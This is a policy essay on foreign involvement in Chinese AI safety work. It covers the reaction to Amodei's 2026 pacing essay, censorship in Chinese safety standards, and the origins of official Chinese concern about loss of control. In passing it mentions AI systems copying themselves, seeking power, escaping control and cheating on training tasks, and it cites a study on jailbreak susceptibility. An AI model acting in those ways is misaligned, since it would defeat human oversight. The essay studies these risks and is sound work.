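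Chinese officials may care about AI risk and still leave some safety research unfunded. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the research firm Trivium, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. An official who thinks this way could fund tests of AI agents but refuse to fund a study of whether China should train its next model more slowly. The tests would create real careers in safety, but the study would still need another funder.

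Foreign salaries can support some people whom Chinese employers overlook, within the limits of the police filing, but they can't replace Chinese employers at any scale. A foundation with $5 million might create more jobs in China by funding research abroad than by paying salaries, if that research produced a test of agents convincing enough that nine companies each hired six more people to run it.

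## The case against outside involvement

Outsiders who back Chinese institutions, hold dialogues, publish evidence or pay salaries assume that careful involvement can do some good. Those who doubt this have little in common. An editorial writer in Beijing may think that foreign safety campaigners serve American power, while an American critic may think that they are helping a censor. A cautious sympathiser may only want them to wait. Answering one objection can strengthen another. A foundation that left every decision to a Chinese ministry might reassure the editorial writer but would appal the American critic.

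### Safety as containment

The suspicion that Western calls for caution are meant to hold China back was voiced most fully in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed giving outside evaluators access like an employee's inside each leading company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly backed the call to slow down.

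In the same essay, Amodei called for democracies to keep their AI lead over China "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He urged US policymakers not to sell China advanced AI chips, to crack down on smuggling, and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission, a practice known as distillation. He expected these measures, if they worked, to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years.

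Chinese state media replied within a day or two. A Global Times editorial on 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook" "packed with containment provisions", as Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. The editorial also claimed that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control worldwide, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

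China Daily followed on 14 September with an editorial saying that the American companies wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the editorial's comparison of the companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. China Daily also said that Washington was moving its restrictions from chips to software because chip controls had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models.

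The foreign ministry's response that day was shorter and more ambiguous. Xinhua's English report, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), quotes the spokesperson Guo Jiakun objecting to "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". An English reader could easily take this as a dismissal of AI risk. In the Chinese version, which the Hong Kong news service etnet printed, he objected to spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), a phrase that fits claims about a Chinese threat at least as well as claims about dangerous AI.

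Bloomberg asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry to clarify, and to say how China assessed AI's risks, including its use to make biological weapons. The written answer appears in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026). Guo didn't address biological weapons directly, but he called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control" and said China took AI's risks seriously. The ministry thus endorsed the concern behind the American proposal a day after objecting to the proposal itself.

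Several Chinese scholars and analysts suspected commercial motives as well as national ones. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who has called for the two governments to cooperate on AI safety, said in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued more generally in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that strict rules would slow the leaders' competitors more than the leaders, because established companies can afford audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers. The newspaper's reporters added that Amodei's essay had appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market.

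This suspicion also exists in the United States. The same article quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI official, calling the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests.

#### Why chip controls make this plausible

A chip ban can't be as selective as a safety rule that targets a dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, because the same chips train hospital software, translation tools and the models that safety researchers want to study. From China, a ban therefore looks like a limit on the whole industry.

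Anthropic has also been open about wanting that limit. Testifying for the company, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* opens with the claim that democracies must lead in AI.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", and in his September essay he presented pacing as a way to gain time without giving up America's lead. His reasoning is that a country well ahead of its rival can slow down when one with no lead might not dare to. This is coherent, but it makes China's acceptance of second place a condition of everyone's safety. Chinese readers would be right to conclude that the essay is partly about holding China back.

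It doesn't follow that the safety concern is a pretext. Amodei also proposed constraints on his own company, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. The chip controls don't seem to depend on the safety argument and would probably stay without it. President Trump rejected the slowdown and still kept controls on the most advanced chips, although he was willing to sell China some weaker ones.

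#### Accepting the risk but not the remedy

The best reply to the containment objection comes from Chinese researchers who share the suspicion but still want cooperation. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology companies gain policy influence and higher valuations when they portray AI as dangerous, but he also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously. Zhou Mi, who studies trade at a Chinese research academy, described American thinking as zero-sum in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). He concluded that the major economies need to coordinate because no country can handle AI's challenges alone.

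Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua worries that "security" may become a tool for restricting China, but he told AFP that both countries were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks. Even the China Daily editorial ended by recommending cooperation wherever neither country could manage the consequences alone.

Chinese regulators made a similar distinction. On the day of Guo's first answer, a Chinese standards body released a new version of the national AI safety framework. The framework warned of a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Amodei had given this as his first reason for slowing down.

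The containment objection applies much more strongly to some kinds of outside involvement than to others. When an American asks Chinese companies to slow down while Washington restricts their access to chips, the request plainly serves American interests. A foreign scientist who publishes a test for loss of control over AI isn't asking anyone to fall behind, though the test will be more credible from a university than from a company that lobbies for the chip restrictions.

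### Safety as performance or political control

Some Western critics have the opposite worry, that outsiders too readily believe Chinese institutions. Thomas Mahnken, who works at an American defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected China was not having a parallel conversation about the risks of AI. He was more concerned that Americans would tie themselves "in knots" worrying and go too slowly. If he was right, a safety declaration signed by China would not constrain China and would slow down only the countries that took it seriously.

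Alex Colville of the China Media Project has a better-documented complaint. He thinks foreigners misunderstand what many Chinese institutions mean when they talk about AI safety. His main evidence is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and guard against 31 main risks, with violations of the party's "core socialist values" at the top of the list. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, tests whether a model will answer that advocating human rights can threaten state power.

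Ten of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to these standards. Colville infers the standards probably reflect reasonably well what "safety" meant in the pledge. He also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model suggested some, and added government-sponsored alternatives and a reminder about national unity.

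If Colville is right, outsiders who mean to prevent catastrophes may end up assisting repression. 80,000 Hours asks readers to consider what harmful uses of AI might result if they helped make a useful compromise easier to reach. It also warns that someone who joins a leading Chinese AI company to work on safety might simply speed up AI development and worsen the race.

The technical problem is that many safety methods work regardless of what developers use them to forbid. Engineers who can train a model to refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen can use much the same training to make it refuse to discuss democracy in Taiwan. Better control over an AI agent also makes it more useful commercially, and perhaps militarily.

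#### What experts say in Chinese

The claim that China has no real conversation about AI risk is the easiest part of this objection to answer. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls this assumption "quite silly", and most of the remarks it collects were made in Chinese for a domestic audience.

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua, gave a speech in Wuzhen in 2022 about how hard neural networks are to control. He said people had once expected to lose control of robots only when the robots approached human intelligence, but had "already lost control" of them while their intelligence was still rudimentary. He has also repeatedly called for international cooperation.

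Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He later said that the right approach was to build stronger shields, not to blunt the spear. If these scientists were reciting an official line for foreigners, they probably wouldn't disagree with each other or change their positions as much as they do.

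Sincerity is still hard to judge from speeches. The survey notes that prominent people in China sometimes repeat messages they have been told to promote, and that others may talk about AI risk to look farsighted. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Huang's academy hasn't produced much safety research. The speeches are good evidence against Mahnken's suspicion, but they don't show how much any of these people would give up for safety. Companies have a weak record of keeping their promises, which is a reason for doubt.

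Colville's evidence about censorship is solid, but an agency that censors can also be concerned about loss of control. The Cyberspace Administration, which wrote the standards he criticises, also guided work on China's AI safety framework. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, an expert commentary on the regulator's website said that the framework's principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival. A foreigner who refuses all contact with *anquan* work because some of it is censorship would also miss the work on preventing loss of control.

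Outsiders can instead judge projects by what else they make possible:

| Project | Likely benefit for severe risks | Likely value to a censor or a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a person can stop an AI agent | High | Low for a censor, though the results may help to improve the agent |
| Screening orders for dangerous DNA | High for biological weapons | Very low |
| Training models to refuse dangerous requests | High for misuse | High, because the same training can cover political topics |
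| Stopping agents from cheating on training tasks | Moderate | Low for a censor but high for a commercial or military rival |

These ratings are rough judgements, so a funder should ask specialists about any particular project. But they suggest that foreigners can help with some severe risks while producing very little that a censor could use.

For the harder cases, 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether the same or worse would happen anyway. Chinese companies already know how to make a chatbot avoid Taiwan, so one more paper on refusals may add little. The question is useful but easy to misuse, because almost anyone can tell themselves that somebody else would have done the work. Teaching a particular company to train its models to refuse is much harder to excuse than publishing a general method, since whoever does the teaching can usually find out what the company has to block.

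Even so, Colville writes that scientists and policymakers on both sides are right to seek dialogue about catastrophic risks, as long as they keep these differences in view.

### Premature outreach

Some people who want Chinese safety work to grow still fear introducing it badly. Suppose a few foreign volunteers translate a popular essay on AI catastrophe and choose a Chinese term for "alignment" that sounds faintly religious. A journalist copies the term into a mocking article, which is the first thing a ministry official reads on the subject. A professor who had planned a cautious lecture decides to talk about something else. A better translation appears two years later, but by then the first one is hard to replace.

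This example is invented, but it draws on real material. The Chinese and English versions of the scientists' London statement give different basic figures, and Lao Mein thought that the foreign movement promoting AI safety would put off engineers who found the subject interesting. In both cases, people could think less of AI safety because someone presented it badly.

80,000 Hours, which published its first guide to China-related careers in 2018, now warns that people who work on neglected problems can also do unusual damage when they get things wrong. It tells readers to build a good network, learn a lot and avoid acting alone "even when you think it is justified".

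Suppose ten foundations are each considering a publicity campaign in China that would do harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If any of them can launch the campaign alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If at least six have to agree, the chance falls to roughly one in 7,000. Real foundations read the same reports and ask the same advisers, so they often make the same mistakes, and consulting each other protects them less than this. Consultation still helps, particularly if it includes Chinese researchers who will have to live with the result.

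Giving every foundation a veto would also be a mistake, and requiring a majority would be better. If the campaign were good and each foundation had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, at least one would block it about 65% of the time.

Outsiders can also harm the individuals they mean to help. 80,000 Hours notes that studying abroad for more than six months may disqualify a Chinese applicant from certain public-sector jobs, such as some police posts. Few AI researchers want police jobs, but a foundation that offers a year in London should know which jobs its fellows may become ineligible for and tell them before they accept.

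#### The cost of waiting

Such caution carries little risk when not much will change in the next few years. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, their systems would reach the same point between about October 2027 and April 2028. A foundation that began a two-year consultation when the essay came out would not finish until September 2028.

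These dates are very uncertain. Amodei offered a worry rather than a calculation, he runs a company with an interest in the answer, and the lag may shrink or grow. But a two-year wait could do harm even if he isn't exactly right, because a test that a Chinese laboratory could have used in 2027 may be much less useful once the systems it was designed for are in wide use.

The argument about first impressions has also weakened with time. It was strongest when few people in China had heard of the subject and outsiders could still choose how to introduce it. By July 2026 Xi Jinping had said in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Two months later, many Chinese readers saw the case for slowing down alongside a demand for tighter chip controls. If careful outsiders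 had kept quiet that month, those readers would have seen the same message and fewer alternatives.

Some narrower subjects are still new to most Chinese officials, and a bad introduction to these could matter as much as ever. Urgency also makes mistakes more likely. Outsiders can therefore move quickly on work they can correct later and slowly on everything else. If a published test contains an error, its makers can fix it the following week. They can send a draft glossary to five Chinese researchers, who may reject half the terms before anyone else sees them. A public campaign, or a new office in Beijing under a foreign name, is much harder to reverse.

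80,000 Hours seems to have reached a similar position. It expects the typical person working on coordination between China and the West to have little impact, and it warns that some could do harm. It still recommends the work to people well suited to it, because in the few situations where one person can make a difference, the difference could be very large.

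## Where China's interest in AI safety came from

Outsiders who fear introducing AI safety badly assume that Chinese concern about it depends a good deal on what foreigners say. Wagner thought Chinese researchers were mostly echoing Western ideas. If so, their concern could fade once "AI safety" looked like an American strategy. If Chinese scientists and officials mostly developed the concern themselves, foreigners deserve less credit for it and would find it harder to undermine.

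The concern could be imported, home-grown or both, and each account predicts something different:

| | Imported | Home-grown | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Follows Western publicity after a short delay | Follows events in China, such as an accident or a stronger Chinese model | Starts early with a few people and spreads when foreign events draw attention to it |
| Citations | Western work throughout | Mostly Chinese work | Western work for the problem, Chinese work or policy for the remedy |
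| Vocabulary | Translated terms in their Western senses | Established party and engineering terms | Old Chinese phrases with new meanings |
| Who spoke first | People with foreign co-authors or funders | People without such ties | Senior people who know both worlds |

Citations are the weakest of these tests because most of the literature on AI catastrophe is in English, so even a scientist who was worried before reading it would cite Western papers. Timing can mislead too, because a new product may alarm people in two countries at once. The most useful evidence therefore comes from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when the subject was still obscure.

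### Writing before ChatGPT

In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, published an article about a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that he saw no fundamental barrier to building one by imitating the brain, physically or in simulation. He thought such machines might improve themselves, and that people would know by 2025 whether machines could overtake humans.

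Huang was mostly hopeful. He expected a superbrain to be less narrow-minded than people, though he admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He ended with his own Classical Chinese translation of a quotation from the British computing pioneer Alan Turing. The article is good evidence of early Chinese interest in superhuman AI, but much weaker evidence of early concern about it.

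The most detailed early text on the dangers is a 2021 paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Huang wrote with Wen Gao and five others. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Huang, Gao and their co-authors argued that an AGI that improved itself could cause an "intelligence explosion", a phrase the British mathematician I. J. Good coined in 1965. Sheehan quotes their conclusion that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

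The paper names three sources of danger: people can't interpret the models, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a machine's "consciousness" may be uncontrollable. These correspond roughly to an earlier Western scheme of assurance (checking what a system is doing), robustness (working safely in unexpected conditions) and specification (pursuing the goals its makers intended). The remedies are also familiar. The paper recommends that developers understand their systems better, align and control them, and standardise how they build and train them.

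The paper's details are much odder. One section recommends basing AGI on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, in the hope that it will develop a humanlike consciousness. Elsewhere the paper treats consciousness as something that helps a machine escape control. It calls evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary candidate solutions and keep the best, a "feasible route" to giving AGI human values, but the next paragraph says that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult and that only emulating a whole brain would work.

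The paper's muddle is decent evidence against simple copying, since a translation of one Western paper would probably have been tidier, though it doesn't show that China had a mature research programme. The passage on emulating a brain also fits Huang's own 2015 article. The outline of the problem very likely came from abroad, but the authors seem to have done some of the reasoning, good and bad, themselves.

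Zhang Bo of Tsinghua came to worry about loss of control for a different reason. His concern came from the engineering faults of neural networks and didn't depend on superintelligence. He divides AI into three generations. The first relied on rules and was rigid, the second learns from data but is hard to control or explain, and the third should combine the strengths of both. In 2022 he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, and worried more about deepfake fraud. He was probably not repeating the Western case for catastrophic risk, since that case includes weapons.

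It is hard to call any of these scientists a purely domestic voice, given their time abroad. Zhang spent two years at the University of Illinois in connection with the AI research group he helped set up at Tsinghua in 1978. Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Lab, worked at IBM in the United States for more than a decade, and Andrew Yao spent thirty years at American universities. But Yao returned to China in 2004 and began to mention AI safety in public talks only around 2020, so he didn't simply bring the concern back from the United States.

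The earliest notable official text also predates ChatGPT. In September 2021, the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which Xue Lan chaired, called for AI to be "always under human control". Sheehan treats this as the first hint that concern about frontier safety was entering policy, though it was non-binding guidance from one ministry. Before then, Chinese leaders had long promised to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but he thinks they mainly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology.

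### ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit

Discussion of AI safety grew quickly in both China and the West in the first half of 2023, in response to ChatGPT. The growth in China is therefore weak evidence that the concern was imported. Although the technology came from abroad, a scientist in Hangzhou could try ChatGPT, or a Chinese imitation, and become worried without reading any American essays about extinction.

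Foreign scientists did share their Chinese colleagues' concerns and help them reach a larger audience. In June 2023, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on frontier AI safety with prominent Chinese and Western researchers. In a paper that October, Yao and Xue joined Bengio and Hinton in asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The international scientific dialogues began the same month.

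Yao was already speaking about AI safety before these meetings, so they can't have given him the idea, but they may well have made him blunter. The October paper mentioned human extinction, which a Chinese professor can raise more comfortably alongside two other Turing Award winners.

Xi Jinping introduced his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and called for AI to remain under human control, almost exactly as the science ministry's committee had two years earlier. China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain a few weeks later. The summit came too late to have caused that line in Xi's initiative, although officials who knew it was coming may have wanted a Chinese proposal ready beforehand. Foreign influence is clearest in China's signature, since Britain organised the summit and invited China, but the declaration put no new requirements on anyone.

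### The party decision and the three frameworks

When the party leadership called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, it did not define the danger. Two months later, TC260 did so in its AI Safety Governance Framework, the first of three annual versions. In the English text from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, TC260 says the framework is meant to implement Xi's 2023 initiative (*AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, 2024).

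The wording on loss of control changed each year. The comparison below relies on NDTV for the first two versions and on the Chinese preface of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) for the third.

| Version | What TC260 wrote about loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | It can't be ruled out that a future AI will obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control |
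| 2.0, September 2025 | AI could make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. A new principle calls for "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows an accelerating tendency to improve itself, and people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will exceed their foresight and control. The principle remains |

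The biggest change is that the 2026 text describes a present tendency rather than a possible future. The change has limits, because the 2026 text also calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and all three versions are guidance that doesn't legally bind companies.

The 2024 scenario has at least two possible sources. Six months earlier, Chinese and foreign scientists meeting in Beijing had listed self-copying and power-seeking as red lines. Self-awareness was not on their list, but the 2021 paper had treated "consciousness" as a main source of danger. Concordia AI's spring 2024 report found that Chinese researchers were already evaluating language models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". TC260's drafters could have taken the whole scenario from Chinese sources, though some of those sources had borrowed from abroad.

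According to Lin (2025), in the state newspaper article *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, the government drafted version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework with research organisations and leading companies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat the framework as a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. They see in it growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

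Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei cited self-improving AI as a reason to slow down. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the internet regulator among the drafters. They could not have written and translated the document in two days, since it has about 130 pages in Chinese and English, including an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. Amodei and the drafters were probably reacting to the same technical progress, although Western researchers had discussed self-improvement for decades.

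### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, between the first two frameworks, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. An expert lectures the party's 24 top officials at these sessions, which are important signals of their priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reports that the official summary was the first government text to mention "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. The summary also called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which Concordia considered among the most specific safety mechanisms in any high-level document until then.

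The emphasis on early warning could have come from abroad, since it had been a theme of the scientists' Venice meeting and of CnAISDA's proposal in Paris that February. A domestic origin would be more direct. In its 2024 decision, the party had already called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" for biological hazards, in the same passage as AI safety. Officials could have applied their own disaster planning to AI without drawing on the Venice meeting.

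The choice of lecturer also counts against the idea that a worried scientist persuaded the leadership. Gao gave the 2018 lecture, but the 2025 lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a computer vision expert who has rarely discussed large models in public. The summary didn't mention AGI either. Concordia suggests that the leaders' interest may have followed the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Carnegie Endowment noticed that after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January, China increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth and also talked more concretely about catastrophic risks. Leaders who expect AI to run much of the economy have good reason to consider what happens if it fails.

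### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026. The second of four points in his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), was about strengthening awareness of risk. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to stay "always under human control". Near the end, he said that people must keep improving "measures to forestall loss of control" as AI advances. The Chinese text uses *shikong* for "loss of control".

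Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had raised the danger at a Politburo session about future technologies in general. She thought he might not mean the same thing as foreign safety researchers. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to use human control more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement and power.

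By this stage the vocabulary was circulating mainly among Chinese institutions. TC260 had made "preventing loss of control" (防范失控) a principle in September 2025, and Xi used the same four characters ten months later. Two months after that, TC260 opened the preface to version 3.0 with a sentence from his speech, took the guiding principle from his second point and promised to look for answers to the four "questions of our times" he had posed.

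The foreign ministry also borrowed its warning about AI. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun called in September for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". He was closely paraphrasing Xi's July sentence, so his remarks are good evidence of the official line but don't show that the ministry had assessed the danger for itself. The repetition also makes the line more likely to last, because Chinese officials who want to raise loss of control can now cite Xi instead of a foreigner.

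### What paper counts and opinions can show

Research output is a better guide to what scientists work on. In its spring 2024 report, Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety a month over the previous six months, a substantial portion of them from 11 research groups. It counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The April 2026 figure is almost four times the earlier six-month average, but it covers only one month, and researchers often post papers in bursts around conference deadlines.

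The total depends on what Concordia classes as frontier safety. The 2024 report includes research on making models forget dangerous knowledge, on the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and on power-seeking. Other work is harder to place. In April 2025 Concordia's newsletter featured a paper in which researchers at Beijing Foreign Studies University looked for neurons in a language model that respond to China's "core socialist values", then switched some off to see what changed. Similar methods might help find deception inside a model, but this experiment was about official values. The same issue covered a Chinese and Singaporean study which found that reasoning models that handle both images and text were about 37% more susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, than the models they were built on. How much this matters for catastrophic misuse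 depends on whether the jailbreaks produce something dangerous, such as a recipe for a pathogen, or only something like an insult.

A strict reader might accept only about half of the 57 papers and report 28, while a generous one might add 30 and report 87 for the same month. Both could still find rapid growth if they applied their rules consistently. But these totals wouldn't show whether safety had become a larger share of Chinese AI research, because papers on every AI topic may have multiplied too. They also wouldn't show why researchers wrote the papers. A paper on deceptive models counts the same whether its author was responding to a British study or to deceptive behavior in a Chinese model.

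More papers don't automatically make products safer either. In May 2026, Concordia AI said its tests of AI models showed better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control.

Papers and speeches show only the views of people who care enough to write or speak. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* features three scientists because they are among the most vocal, so they can't represent their colleagues, let alone students or the public. An opinion poll can reach quieter people, but its results depend heavily on the Chinese wording. A student who says she is worried about AI *anquan* (safety or security) may be thinking of stolen data. A question about *shikong* (loss of control) would come closer to frontier safety.

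Pollsters also have to distinguish between whether experts believe a risk is real and how much priority they give it. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could bring loss of control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control was unlikely soon. An expert there could therefore tell pollsters both that AI might escape human control and that the government should spend its money elsewhere.

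### China's own motives

Social stability is the domestic motive that is easiest to find in official documents. The party grouped AI safety with disasters and public health threats, and the internet regulator's first AI rules dealt with what people might read or be tricked by. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, writing in DigiChina's forum, connects Xi's support for AI with his focus on stability and expects stricter testing before release. A government that cared only about stability could have stopped at content rules and emergency plans, but China's also wrote about machines that copy themselves and compete with people for control.

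Cybersecurity accounts for more of the recent attention. An agency that has to protect power stations from hackers has reason to worry about an AI agent that finds software flaws by itself, even without the influence of foreign philosophy. TC260 is a cybersecurity committee, and it published the first framework during the regulator's annual cybersecurity publicity week, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, caused a surge in policy attention to agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Several agencies issued warnings, and TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. At that year's World AI Conference, Brian Tse told Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, that he had seen more discussion of cybersecurity in China.

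China seeks international standing, which explains much of its AI safety diplomacy. At Davos in early 2025, a member of the Communist Party's seven-man top leadership warned against unrestrained AI competition, according to *AI Safety in China #19*. In his 2026 speech, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries and celebrated a new international AI organisation in Shanghai. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Chinese leaders treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while China's models lagged. As the models catch up, the leaders gain more by showing that they share foreign concerns.

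Lu's observation fits a less calculating motive equally well, since a country with stronger models also has more to fear from them. With either motive, official concern should rise as China's AI capability grows, and it has risen since 2024.

None of these three motives explains why some scientists wrote about the subject before 2023, when it offered little prestige. Their own judgement is the best explanation, though Zhang's job at a security company also gave him a commercial interest. Observers disagree about how much these scientists influenced the government. Sheehan thinks senior academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, because they fill China's advisory bodies. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that many academic debates on AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policymaking. Both can be right if scientists shape guidance such as the TC260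 frameworks but have much less say over binding law.

CNA reports that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable. The mixture of motives also helps explain this view, since people who came to the subject through disaster planning and network security would naturally expect standards, inspections and drills to work. Tse told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

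### What foreign contact changed

Foreign contact plausibly caused the steps that needed a foreign counterpart. China signed the Bletchley Declaration because there was a summit, and CnAISDA took its role because other countries already had institutes. Individual experts also brought in ideas from abroad. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, who had taken part in unofficial talks with American think tanks, published an essay in a party journal in February 2025. Its three categories of risk echo those in the *International AI Safety Report*, and it mentions the American safety institute as a possible model for China. But his main conclusion, that existential risk from AI belonged on the national security agenda, was a judgement about Chinese policy.

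Other steps would probably have happened without foreign involvement, though it helped. Yao would very likely have kept talking about AI safety without Bengio, but perhaps to smaller audiences. TC260 was going to write an AI framework anyway, because Xi's initiative and the party's decision both called for something like it. International discussion of self-copying and power-seeking may have led the framework to include those dangers a year or two sooner.

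The origin of "always under human control", the oldest and most important phrase in the official record, is uncertain. Xue's committee used it before ChatGPT, Bletchley or the scientific dialogues, so none of these was the source. It could have come from the many sets of AI principles that foreign governments and companies had published by 2021, or from the party's old habit of calling for controllable technology. Only the committee's drafts or its members' memories could settle the question. It is also unclear what led Xi to say *shikong* in public. A scientist, a security official or a speechwriter with a copy of the 2025 framework could have suggested it.

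Chinese concern about AI safety no longer seems to depend on its Western advocates. In September 2026 state newspapers were denouncing the best-known of them as a cold warrior, which gave officials a good excuse to drop the concern if it had rested on his reputation. TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI that same week, but the document was probably too far along to withdraw. ByteDance's new alignment department in October and the People's Daily article of 1 December are better evidence that the concern outlasted the attacks on him.

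## Whether foreign help should be visible

A foreign backer may want to stay out of sight for fear of harming the professor or laboratory it supports, since either is easier to damage than a national policy. Whether this would help depends partly on how much harm comes from being seen as foreign-backed.

### Experiments on foreign criticism

The closest evidence comes from surveys about human rights. *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2018) surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. A control group only answered the questions. The rest first read that a spokeswoman for either the United States or the African Union had criticised the state of women's rights in China and said that the government must improve them.

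People who read the American version were about 6.6 percentage points less likely than the control group to say that women's rights weren't good enough, and 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition for improvements. The African Union's criticism had no effect in either direction, so using a neutral source avoided the backlash without making the message more persuasive.

Perceived hostility seems to have mattered more than foreignness. The backlash was stronger among people with more national pride and among those who distrusted Washington's policy towards China. It vanished when Gruffydd-Jones added a sentence blaming China's government and not its people, though he was asking the same respondents a second time, which may explain part of the change. Blaming the government is of little use for AI safety, because outsiders need its cooperation.

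The same researcher ran a more realistic experiment in 2018, in which 1,211 people read news stories about women's organisations, including some about the closure of a women's centre. When a story focused on American demands to reopen the centre, readers were 9.5 points less willing to "like" an activist group's post and 12.4 points less likely to choose a women's group for a donation. Neither news of the closure without the American demands nor a foreign ranking that put China below the United States, Russia and Vietnam on gender equality produced a backlash. Readers took foreign facts much better than foreign demands, which is encouraging for people who publish test results.

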